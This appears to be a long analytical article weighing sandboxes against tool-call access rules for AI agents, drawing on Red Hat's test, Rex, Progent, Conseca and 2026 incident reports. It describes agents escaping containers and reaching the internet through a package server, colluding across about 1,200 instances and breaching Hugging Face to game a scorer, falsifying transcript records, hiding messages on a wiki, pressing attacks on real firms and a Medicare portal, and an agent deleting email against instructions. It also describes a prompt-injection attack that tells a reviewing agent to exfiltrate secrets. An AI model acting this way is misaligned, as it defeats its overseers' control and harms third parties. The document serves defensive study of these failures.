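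Rashidi describes two studies of this problem. One introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks and combined three defences, which were rewriting the prompt, watching for changes, and merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts. Together, the defences cut the share of runs with this problem from 12 to 8 percent. The other found that web pages can change between an agent's plan and its click, and that attackers can exploit this in ten open-source browser agents.

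An agent may also receive write access for one part of a task and keep it for the rest. PORTICO, an access-control system in Rashidi's survey, addresses this with permissions that expire when the subtask ends. A related attack exploits clients that inspect a tool's description when they first connect and trust the tool from then on. The tool's owner can later change what it does without losing that trust. Rashidi argues that all these cases arise because the system checks once and then trusts the result indefinitely. Saltzer and Schroeder worried about the same shortcut in 1975.

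In a sandbox, too, a value can change between being checked and being used. A host name on an egress allowlist may point to a harmless address when it is checked and a different one later. Sandlock therefore looks up each name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses only that address afterwards. It also pauses every process that could alter a program's arguments in memory before passing them to the developer's policy. If it can't pause them all, it doesn't start the program.

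The general remedy is to make the check and the action use the same object. The payment service can look for an earlier refund and record the new one in a single database transaction, so no other refund can happen in between. An agent's runtime can save the developer-approved script where the agent can't change it, then run that copy. A gateway can't do this alone when the data it relies on is stored in another system, such as the shop's order database.

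### "Read-only" access to the web

An agent that only looks things up has no obvious need to change anything on the web, so an operator might allow it to send only GET requests, the kind a browser sends to fetch a page. Web standards class GET as a safe method. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* explains that a client using a safe method isn't asking the server to change anything. The server can still change its own data, for instance by recording the visit.

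GET requests are read-only only if the website follows that convention. A badly designed site might delete a page or publish a comment when somebody opens a particular link. A proxy that checks only the type of request would allow this, because the request looks like any other page visit. GET requests also send information, even to well-designed sites. The address can contain text, such as a search term, so a script could put a customer's name in an address and send it to a stranger's server.

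OpenAI acknowledged in September 2026 that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that the agents posted to one of these sites, DSEWiki, from an environment meant to let them read the internet but not write to it.

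An operator who needs a firm guarantee could give the agent a stored copy of the pages and no live connection. Otherwise, the operator should limit the agent to sites whose behaviour somebody has checked.

### Red Hat's test with three pods

In July 2026, the software company Red Hat (2026) published a small test of two kinds of protection, separately and together. It ran the same coding agent, OpenCode, in three pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs containers), all with the same container image and language model, Gemma4-31b.

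The first pod ran in a virtual machine with Kata Containers and had no filter on its network traffic. The second ran on the host's kernel and used OpenShell, an open-source agent sandbox that NVIDIA started. The third ran OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

OpenShell combines Landlock and seccomp with a network proxy. Red Hat (2026) explains in a companion article that the proxy checks the destination, the port and the program making the connection, and can also check the type and path of a web request. It refuses anything the policy doesn't list. In the test, the policy listed only the server that ran the language model.

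#### Stealing secrets

In the first attack scenario, a stranger submitted a harmless code change. The accompanying message contained instructions for the reviewing agent to collect its environment variables, which often include access keys, and send them to a supposed compliance dashboard. Red Hat adapted the idea from Microsoft's research on prompt injection in GitHub pull requests.

Red Hat assumed that some injection would eventually succeed, so it ran the final command directly in each pod instead of testing whether the model would follow injected instructions. This is a sensible way to test a control that has to work when the model fails, but it doesn't show how often the control would be needed.

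With Kata alone, the secrets reached the attacker's server, because a virtual machine treats this as normal network traffic. In both pods with OpenShell, the proxy refused the connection because the server wasn't on its list of allowed servers.

#### Changing another container's files

The other attack used Copy Fail, a flaw present in the Linux kernel since 2017. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, and containers built from the same image share these copies. The flaw let an ordinary program alter the in-memory copy of a file it was only allowed to read. If another container then loaded that file, it would get the altered version, even though the original on disk was unchanged.

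Red Hat aimed the exploit at a harmless text file. To check whether the damage had spread, it started a new container from the same image on the same machine and read the file there. It cleared the machine's cached copies between runs so one run couldn't affect the next.

With OpenShell alone, the new container received the altered text, even though all of OpenShell's protections were on. Landlock allowed the program to read the file, and the kernel bug then let it alter the host's cached copy. Red Hat rejects blocking the affected kernel feature with seccomp because encryption software needs it. With Kata, the exploit changed nothing, because the virtual machine doesn't use the host's cached copies.

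| Attack | Kata only | OpenShell only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sending secrets to an attacker | Succeeded | Blocked | Blocked |
| Altering another container's file | Blocked | Succeeded | Blocked |

Red Hat adds that an attacker could in theory use such a flaw to alter OpenShell itself, because its proxy and supervisor run on the same kernel as the agent. That is a good reason to put a separate kernel underneath a sandbox that enforces rules.

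#### How much the test can settle

Red Hat has a stake in the result. It sells OpenShift, the platform that provides the Kata virtual machines, and it helps maintain OpenShell, which it ships as a preview in its AI product. The experiment's design favours combining the two tools, because each attack targets something that one of them doesn't try to stop. Red Hat tested neither an ordinary Kubernetes network rule, which might have blocked the theft in the Kata pod, nor a patched kernel, which would have resisted Copy Fail in the OpenShell pod.

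Red Hat advertised benchmark data in the article's title but published no measurements of overhead, so a company can't tell from this test how much the second layer slows the system or how much memory it uses.

The test also did not include any rule about tool calls. OpenShell's policy had to permit only one destination. The support agent also needs the payment service, and if the policy permitted that too, the proxy would let the mistaken $450 refund through. Wang and Zheng note a similar problem with AI providers, where a program allowed to contact a provider's address for legitimate reasons can also reach a service there that an attacker controls. Red Hat's results support combining a separate kernel with network rules, but the test did not assess the value of refund rules.

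### Rex: checking every operation in a script

Trusted Remote Execution (Rex), which AWS released as open-source software in May 2026, addresses the `run_python` problem by requiring agents to write scripts in Rhai, a small language with no built-in access to files, programs or the network. A Rhai script can do calculations and evaluate conditions on its own. For anything else, it must call an operation that Rex provides, and Rex checks each call against a Cedar policy.

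AWS's *Introducing Trusted Remote Execution* gives a short example. The script writes a greeting to a file, then reads it back. The policy permits only opening and reading:

```
permit(
  principal,
  action in [
    file_system::Action::"open",
    file_system::Action::"read"
  ],
  resource
);
```

1. The script calls Rex's write operation, which would have to create the file.
2. Rex asks Cedar whether the policy permits creating it.
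3. No rule does, so Rex returns an error that names the action and the file. It never makes the system call.
4. The owner of the machine adds "create" and "write" to the policy. The same script now runs to the end.

This lets the policy cover operations inside the script, which a gateway can't inspect. The owner approves reads or writes as they happen, rather than approving "run this script" as a whole. Renaming a command doesn't bypass the policy, because the script can't start programs unless Rex offers an operation for it. When Rex refuses an operation, the agent receives the error and can change its plan.

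The script also has no control over the policy. Trusted Remote Execution's *Remote Execution via SSM* describes a set-up in which the caller sends only the script and the machine's owner keeps the policy. AWS's identity system determines which policy each caller gets, and Cedar determines what the script may do under it. A monitoring agent could get a policy that permits reading logs, and an agent that handles outages could get one that also permits restarting a service.

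#### What Rex's rules still miss

The owner has to narrow the sample policy because the bare word `resource` at the end matches every file. As written, it would let a script read private keys as easily as logs if Rex's own account had access to them.

Rex also checks each operation separately. In the example from Trusted Remote Execution's *Scripts that can only do what you allow*, Rex lets a script read a file and then stops it from writing to the same file. The denial is harmless there, but if a script moves a file by copying it and deleting the original, and the policy forbids only the deletion, two copies remain. Permitted operations can also combine to do something the owner didn't want, such as reading a confidential file and then writing its contents to a shared directory.

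#### Doing without Python and the shell

Rex gains this control by giving up most existing software. A Python programmer who wants to read an Excel file can install a package that already handles the format. Rhai scripts can't use that package, so somebody would have to write an equivalent or add a new operation to Rex. The same is true of the standard shell tools that people combine to solve many small problems. Language models have probably also been trained on far less Rhai than Python, so they may make more mistakes in it.

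The loss is nearly complete for a coding agent, which has to run the project's own tests, compiler and package installer, none of which is written in Rhai. The owner could add an operation that starts Python, but Cedar would then check only the request to run Python, which is the problem Rex was meant to solve.

AWS presents Rex as a tool for work on production systems, such as reading logs, checking disk space and restarting services. It suits this work well because the tasks are limited and a mistake can be expensive. For the support agent, the choice depends on what customers send. A Rhai script could add up the numbers in plain text files with a few columns, but if customers send spreadsheets in many formats, the shop will need Python, and therefore a sandbox.

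### Two literatures that rarely meet

Rashidi looked for comparisons of isolation and access rules in his July 2026 survey, which covers papers from 2023 to 2026 about the boundary between a coding agent's decisions and the machine or tools it uses. He sorted the papers into 17 categories, including isolation, with five papers, and access control, with six. None of those 11 papers tests its own method against one from the other category on a shared benchmark.

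Each team chose its own attacks and reported how well its own method stopped them. The results show that one sandbox blocks certain kinds of data theft and one permission system blocks certain misuses of tools, but they don't show which would have done better against the same attack or how much a company would gain by using both.

Rashidi also found a kind of harm that neither group had studied, in which an agent does something that it has permission to do but that nobody requested. Another team measured this in about 7,500 runs across four agent products. For Claude Code, the rate of such actions was zero when the prompt stated what the agent was authorized to do and 17.1 percent when that statement was removed. An access rule might not prevent these actions, because the agent already has the permissions it uses. A sandbox would block them only if they needed something outside the sandbox.

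His survey has limits, most of which he acknowledges. He is its only author, his search wasn't exhaustive, and he put each paper in a single category even when it combined several ideas. For instance, he counts ceLLMate as isolation, although it controls web requests much as an access-control system would. So the two fields are probably less separate than his categories suggest. But the comparison between them would still be missing if he had sorted one or two papers differently.

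### An experiment that could settle the question

Rashidi proposes running a few isolation systems and a few access-control systems against the same attacks to see whether they are substitutes or complements. He suggests two existing sets of tests. SandboxEscapeBench gives an agent containers with known weaknesses and measures whether it can break out. RedCode has more than 4,000 cases in which an agent might run or write risky code. Both are useful, but they concentrate on what code does to a machine. A comparison based on them alone would favour sandboxes because it wouldn't test for errors such as a wrong refund.

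In a fairer version, researchers would build a support agent like the shop's, with real code execution and a customer database, payment service and mail server filled with invented data. They would run it with no controls, with a sandbox, with access rules on its tools, and with both. The attacks would include kernel exploits, stolen credentials and misleading spreadsheets. Some runs would have no attacker, to measure the agent's own mistakes and unrequested actions.

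The researchers would measure the damage afterwards by counting money paid, records leaked and files changed outside the sandbox. This avoids arguments about whether a control detected an attack. They would also count legitimate complaints that the agent failed to resolve, since otherwise a control that blocks everything would score best.

The most informative number would be the share of attacks that succeed against the sandbox and the access rules together. If adding one control never weakens the other, this share can't exceed the lower of the two controls' individual failure rates. If the controls fail independently, it is about the product of those rates. For example, if 40 percent of attacks succeed against the sandbox alone and 30 percent against the rules alone, independent failures would leave 12 percent successful against both. If every attack that beats the rules also beats the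 sandbox, the figure would be 30 percent, and the sandbox would stop no attacks that the rules miss.

In Red Hat's test, *p* and *q* were each one half and *r* was zero, the best possible result for a combination. But Red Hat chose only two attacks, one for each gap, so its figures can't be used to predict the results of a wider set. In a new experiment, people who don't work for either side should design the attacks and be free to adapt them once they learn which controls are in place.

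The people who write the rules shouldn't see the attacks beforehand. Rashidi points out that every access-control system in his survey assumes that its policy is correct, but a real shop would have to write its refund rules without knowing what the next spreadsheet contains.

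## What failed in recent agent incidents

Nobody has run that experiment yet, so the best available evidence comes from past incidents. One view is that agents do harm by breaking out of their sandboxes, and the other is that they do it with access somebody gave them, as happened at PocketOS.

Four kinds of failure matter here. Code may take over the kernel or virtual machine meant to contain it. An operator may leave a network connection open by mistake. A service on the egress allowlist may have a flaw that lets sandboxed code reach destinations that aren't on the list. Or the agent may misuse permissions that work as intended.

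### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the models' full ability.

According to OpenAI, each run had its own container with a command line, Python and a way to install packages. The containers in these tests had no direct internet connection. They got packages from Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted on its own network, and Artifactory could download missing packages from the internet. Artifactory was in effect an entry on the egress allowlist.

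The trouble began two months earlier, during training. In May, agents whose tasks depended on files they couldn't download started leaving notes for one another on the server. OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them post files, so they didn't need to exploit anything. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the server, and a month later they had administrator rights on it.

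Early in July, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the known weak points and limited the kinds of request agents could make. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again through a different flaw in the same server.

On 9 July, two agents separately escaped their sandbox and gained full control of the virtual machine that held it. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to reach the internet, so it went out through Artifactory, a package server it was permitted to use. Other agents had reached the internet the day before, so agents could probably get out through Artifactory without controlling the virtual machine.

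Once online, agents collected Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the public web and exploited them together with flaws in Hugging Face's software. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production workers, took full control of at least one machine, and gained the equivalent of administrator access to a cluster (a group of machines managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories and obtained some internal data.

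On 19 July, agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to break out of a container on OpenAI's own network and take over the host machine. They then took control of a research cluster. This is the clearest kernel failure in any of these incidents, and it played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The container belonged to the package server, so a microVM around the agents' own code might not have prevented the escape, but updating the server's kernel would have.

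#### Why the agents did it

No attacker was directing these agents. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, all meant to be isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the server. About 700 of them joined the attack.

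Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks. According to Wijk and colleagues, the main aim of the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that agents could get a passing score anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't perform, so the attack gained them nothing.

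Agents often get stuck in ordinary work too. One of the first attempts to break into the package server, on 8 May, came from an agent that had been asked to complete a spreadsheet and couldn't open the files linked in it. The shop's support agent could easily get stuck in a similar way.

#### What OpenAI missed and what it changed

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several warnings. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the test.

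After the breach, OpenAI required every workload in this environment to run in a microVM, initially blocked all outbound connections, and removed Artifactory from the environment. Its new design controls network access separately at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI has also expanded its use of software that reads a model's written reasoning and alerts staff to signs of misconduct.

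OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after studying this incident, so it is weak evidence that the monitors would catch a different one.

The failed repair in early July is more informative because it shows that access control rules are only as reliable as the software that receives the requests. OpenAI had restricted which requests agents could make to the package server, but the agents got out through a flaw that the restrictions didn't cover.

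### Anthropic's tests and the open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations in six of those runs.

All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

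In the first incident, the fictional company had the same name as a real website. Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued the attack.

In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third incident, an unreleased model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. The model stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

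No sandbox boundary broke in these cases, and the models found no new flaws to escape through. The network connection was left open, though closing it is the simplest control in this field. A different kernel wouldn't have helped. The limit existed only as a sentence in the prompt. Because that sentence was false, it offered no protection, and it probably made things worse by giving the models a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

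Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. It promised to monitor test runs more continuously and check its suppliers more strictly. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic later also temporarily halted some training and made organizational changes.

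Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and contrasts them with OpenAI's, in which the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The contrast is fair with regard to how the models got out. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which kept going after it had identified a real company in its reasoning, and Anthropic itself calls the lengths Mythos 5 went to "short of ideal behavior".

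Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test at the same supplier, Irregular, in which a misconfiguration gave models internet access and one of them exploited a real website whose name matched the fictional target's. This closely resembles Anthropic's first incident, so the two companies' reports may describe one faulty environment and shouldn't count as independent evidence of how common such mistakes are. In the same post, OpenAI also described its models going beyond the intended limits of a test at the UK's AI Security Institute.

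### The Medicare statistics portal

An agent with legitimate internet access can also use it to break into a website. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent did this to an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicine as part of an internal test.

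Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how an AI agent found a way around a portal that had refused some of its requests. The agent made the server carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. The article draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, including OpenAI's notice to the agency in charge.

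The portal's own access control failed here. The agent's sandbox, whatever it was, doesn't seem to have been involved. An egress allowlist would not have helped much, since anyone listing sites for research on Australian medical spending would probably have included the portal. A proxy that permitted only known types of query might have stopped the attack, but someone would have had to study the portal first.

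The agency began repairing and hardening the portal once it learned of the flaw. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the minister responsible also asked for the data to be moved to the government's newer, better-protected site. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, but the company didn't notify the agency until 10 September. It sent the notice to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for more than a day. The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation will examine why.

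Early official accounts of the case were also incomplete. In September, Australia's deputy prime minister described the agent's visits to three other government sites as normal. According to the later timeline, the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

### OpenClaw and its owners' accounts

The open-source agent OpenClaw is useful largely because people connect it to their own email, chat and other accounts. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, said it had started deleting her email although she had told it to ask before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. She said her inbox was so large that the software condensed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction.

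The same month, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an OpenClaw agent had submitted. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. The accounts of both cases come mainly from the people affected.

Neither agent had to escape a sandbox. Yue had given hers access to her mailbox, but she had no rule outside the model to limit what it did there. If the mail service or a gateway had required her approval for each deletion, losing a sentence from the conversation wouldn't have mattered. A rule for the blog post is harder to imagine, because the agent was allowed to publish and the problem was what it wrote. The owner could have insisted on approving every post.

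To argue for access rules, Tachyon claims that none of the major OpenClaw incidents involved file access. The claim fits these two cases and may be right about agents that misuse their owners' accounts, but it is too broad if hostile code counts as well. Malicious skills can overwrite scripts on the owner's machine, and a sandbox that protects files could block that.

### Would a better sandbox have contained OpenAI's agents?

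*The AI escape is a red herring*, an October 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, argues that the Hugging Face incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. It was written by the chief executive of Coder, a company in the sandbox market. He thinks the real problem is that buyers can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one, and he recommends the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring scheme first published in March 2026.

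The scheme divides protection into seven layers, which are isolation from the host, resource limits, files, network, credentials, control over actions, and logging. Each layer gets a score for strength:

| Score | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing enforces the limit |
| 1 | The sandboxed code can ignore the limit |
| 2 | Software enforces the limit, and the code can't bypass it from inside, but an operator could reconfigure it |
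| 3 | The kernel enforces the limit, and nobody can undo it once it applies |
| 4 | The protected resource doesn't exist inside the sandbox |

A second score, from 0 to 3, measures how finely the limits can be set. The scheme also lists which layers matter for each threat. Data theft, for example, counts as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. A company that combines several products takes the highest score in each layer. The scheme is a sensible way to compare sandboxes with access rules because it puts both on one scale and shows which layers a product leaves uncovered. So far it covers 26 products, scored mostly from documentation and not by testing.

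The author gives OpenAI's network boundary a 2, and its credentials and control over actions a 0 or 1 each. He couldn't score its isolation from the host because he found it described only as "highly isolated". He doesn't seem to have used OpenAI's August report, which describes the containers and the package server in some detail.

That report supports part of his argument. The agents would probably have stayed inside their containers if the containers had been unable to reach anything with a route to the internet, a restriction that would earn a 4 for the network. OpenAI's repairs moved toward this kind of isolation. The drawback is that agents can't install new packages during a task, and OpenAI had included the package server because some tasks needed it.

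Other parts of his argument fit the report less well. Artifactory, the agents' route out, ran outside their containers, though he describes it as a service running in the sandbox. He contrasts it with stronger boundaries at a lower level, but OpenAI did have separate network controls, which blocked an agent on 9 July. A stronger boundary of the same kind would still have let the agents reach Artifactory. The credentials he blames for the agents' access to Hugging Face were on the public web, so hiding secrets from the sandbox would not have kept them from an agent that was already online.

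His own score of 2 for the network is also a problem for the scheme, because that score meets the threshold for data theft and the boundary still failed. The threshold may be adequate against faulty scripts, but it is too low for agents that can find unknown flaws in the software enforcing the boundary.

He identifies two real gaps in the taxonomy. It has no layer for responses after containment fails, such as shutting down automatically or replacing stolen credentials. It also scores whether a system keeps logs, but not how soon a person learns of a problem. OpenAI's alert of 27 June suggests a third gap, because a person learned of the problem and let the test continue.

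### Sorting the incidents

The table lists what failed in each incident, with an assessment of whether running the agent's code on a separate kernel would have been enough to prevent it.

| Incident | What failed | Would a separate kernel have been enough? | A more direct remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face breach | A permitted service, then Hugging Face's own defences | No | No route from the package server to the internet |
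| OpenAI's research cluster, 19 July | The kernel under the package server | Only if the server had one too | Updating the kernel |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Network configuration | No | Closing the connection and testing it |
| Medicare portal | The portal's access control | No | Repairing the portal, or giving the agent a stored copy of the data |
| PocketOS | Permissions | No | A narrower token, or confirmation before deletion |
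| Yue's inbox | Permissions | No | Approval of each deletion, enforced outside the agent |

On this evidence, agents seldom do harm by breaking the kernel boundary. In the most far-reaching cases, they got out through a network connection that someone had left open or permitted for a good reason. Companies that buy stronger kernel isolation before setting network rules have their priorities backwards.

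These incidents don't clearly favor tool-call rules either. Such rules would have suited PocketOS and Yue's inbox, where the agent made a recognizable request to delete something, but they would have done little against agents that attacked the package server from code, unless someone had limited that server to accepting a few safe requests.

A separate kernel may also look less useful than it is, because attacks that a microVM stops rarely appear in incident reports. An agent also has no reason to attack the kernel while it has an easier way out of the sandbox. If operators close their networks properly, kernel attacks may become more common.

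### The incident data that is missing

These are only a few cases, and most come from two companies that study their own models closely. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern. In several cases, the operator had told the models to attack something and removed the usual safeguards, so we can't infer from these how often a support agent would do the same. The spreadsheet task in May and the Medicare research are better evidence about ordinary work, though both took place inside OpenAI.

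The companies also decide what the public learns. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. Their scope excluded OpenAI's planned repairs and the attack on its own cluster. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had apparently chosen not to disclose its agents' use of the German wiki, although the activity stopped soon after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes a later statement in which OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

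Even complete records may be misleading. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record by making one command look like another. The changes were small, and the agents' reasoning was about the scorer, not human investigators. But an operator who wants reliable evidence should keep a second log that the agent can't alter.

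According to The Decoder, METR's proposed list of what an investigation should establish includes which models were involved, which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed, and whether the developer's planned changes address the cause. To compare isolation with access rules, investigators would also have to record the order in which controls failed and whether the agent was given, found or stole each credential it used.

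Incident counts would need to include blocked attempts as well as successful breaches. A list of breaches alone would make the network controls that stopped an agent on 9 July look useless. The public knows those controls worked only because OpenAI described that day in detail.

Anthropic's six harmful runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but the runs were hacking exercises, and most presumably had no open connection. Nobody has a comparable figure for agents that answer customers or manage email. A wrong refund rarely becomes news, so harm done with valid permissions is probably the most under-reported kind. Companies that run such agents could publish the number of tasks, the number of harmful actions, and the share of those actions in which the agent crossed a boundary. If that share is small, most of these companies should spend any additional money on access rules.

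## Whether rules on tool calls stop attacks without stopping the work

Access rules are worth using only if they block harmful calls and allow useful ones. Researchers measure the two separately. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker gets what they wanted, such as a payment or a stolen file. Task completion, which many papers call utility, is the share of runs in which the agent finishes the user's task.

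Either number can mislead on its own. Suppose the shop tests its support agent on 100 honest complaints, and on 100 more that contain a hidden instruction to refund a stranger:

| Rules | Successful attacks | Honest complaints resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| No refunds at all | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Refunds only to the signed-in customer, up to a limit | 2 of 100 | 77 of 100 |

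The ban on refunds makes the agent useless for most complaints, even though it is the best policy if only attacks are counted. It also matters whether the agent finishes its task during an attack, because an agent that ignores a hidden instruction may still lose track of the complaint.

### Progent: rules that change during a task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that checks each tool call against rules written for the task at hand. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on its arguments. It can compare numbers, look for a value in a list or match a text pattern. Slightly simplified, two rules for the shop could look like this:

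```
allow issue_refund when { orderId == "A-1182" and amount <= 450 }

forbid issue_refund when { payTo == "gift_card" },
  fallback "Refund the original card instead."
```

When the agent requests a refund, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for that tool and puts the forbid rules first.
2. It fills in each rule's conditions with the arguments of the call. The first rule whose conditions hold decides the outcome.
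3. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

This has the same effect as Cedar's default deny and its rule that forbid overrides permit. After a denial, Progent can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. In experiments, Shi and colleagues used a message that explains the denial and repeats the user's original request so the agent can return to its task.

In Progent, unlike in the shop's Cedar policy, a language model writes the rules for each task and revises them as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. At first the rules allow only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent messages to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules for reading email and posting to Slack. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the posting rule to that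 name. One of the recent messages contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The legitimate to-do list and the hidden instruction both reach the agent as text from an email, so either could lead the model to propose looser rules. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, which uses the same kind of automated reasoning as Greenlight. If the old policy already allows every call that the new one allows, the change is a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the solver finds a call that only the new policy allows, and the change needs approval. For example, Progent would automatically lower the refund limit from $450 to $90, but raising it to $2,000 would need approval because the new rule would allow a refund of $451.

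This check guarantees that the agent's permissions never grow without approval, but the initial permissions may still be wrong, and whoever approves an expansion may miss a bad one.

Progent also assumes that the user is honest and only the outside data is hostile. That suits a personal assistant but not the shop, where the user is a customer who may be lying to get a refund. If a model wrote the refund rule from the customer's complaint, the customer could influence the limit. To prevent this, Progent also has fixed rules that people write. It checks these first, and the model's rules can't allow anything they forbid. The shop would have to put its $1,000 limit in these fixed rules.

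### What Progent's tests found

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two benchmarks that hide instructions in the results of tool calls. In AgentDojo, agents handle banking, Slack messages, travel bookings and office work. ASB (Agent Security Bench) has ten scenarios and five kinds of attack. With GPT-4o running the agent and writing the rules, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on ASB. Shi and colleagues report that the agent completed about as many tasks as an unprotected one on both benchmarks.

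Every expansion was approved automatically, to imitate a careless user, so the solver's check blocked nothing in these runs. The protection came from the rules the model wrote. Those it wrote at the start of each AgentDojo task already cut the attack success rate to 2.5 percent. This is encouraging because the agent had not yet read any outside data, so no attacker had a chance to influence those rules.

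No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion of them. Shi and colleagues assumed that this person would reject any change that added a malicious address to the permitted recipients, but real users might not recognize the address as malicious. They would have few updates to review, since only 6 percent were expansions.

The attacks that got past the model's rules on ASB mostly used tools with names and descriptions closely resembling those of legitimate tools. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell them apart unless they knew in advance which tools to trust. They also excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent toward a different hotel, because the user had asked it to book a hotel. They are right that an attacker who controls a hotel's listing could falsify it. But rules on tool calls are worst at catching this kind of harm,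 so the 1.0 percent figure leaves out part of the problem.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (March 2026) objects that Progent doesn't address attacks on what the agent writes, such as false advice to a customer, and that people make mistakes when they write rules by hand. It adds that hostile tool results may cause an update to loosen the rules. The approval step prevents this only if someone refuses bad expansions of the agent's permissions.

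*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that some of AgentDojo's attacks overwrite information that the task needs. In one case, a user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the hidden instruction has replaced the bill's details in the file. No agent could finish that task, whatever its rules, so AgentDojo's task completion rates under attack are too low for every system.

### Rules written by people and rules written by a model

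A hidden instruction can also manipulate the model that writes the rules. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system that avoids this by keeping untrusted text out of that model's input. The model writes a policy from the user's request and context that the developer has declared safe, such as the date, file names and a list of email addresses. Ordinary software then enforces the policy, which stays the same for the whole task.

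For example, a user named Alice asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. Conseca's model writes a rule that the agent may send email only from Alice, only to addresses at her company, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. The model also forbids deleting email, and it gives a reason for each rule that a person can check. The rule for sending email is sensible but loose. If a colleague planted an instruction to send him a confidential file, the rule would allow it as long as the subject line contained "urgent".

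Tsai and Bagdasarian tried Conseca on 20 office tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the agent's model:

| Policy | Tasks completed, average of five trials | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed: everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |
| Fixed: no changes at all | 0.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed about as many tasks as the loose fixed policy and was much safer. It lost two tasks because it denied steps they didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file for a summary, and the simple agent then got stuck. The security result is based on only one planted email, which asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had asked the agent to do what urgent emails requested.

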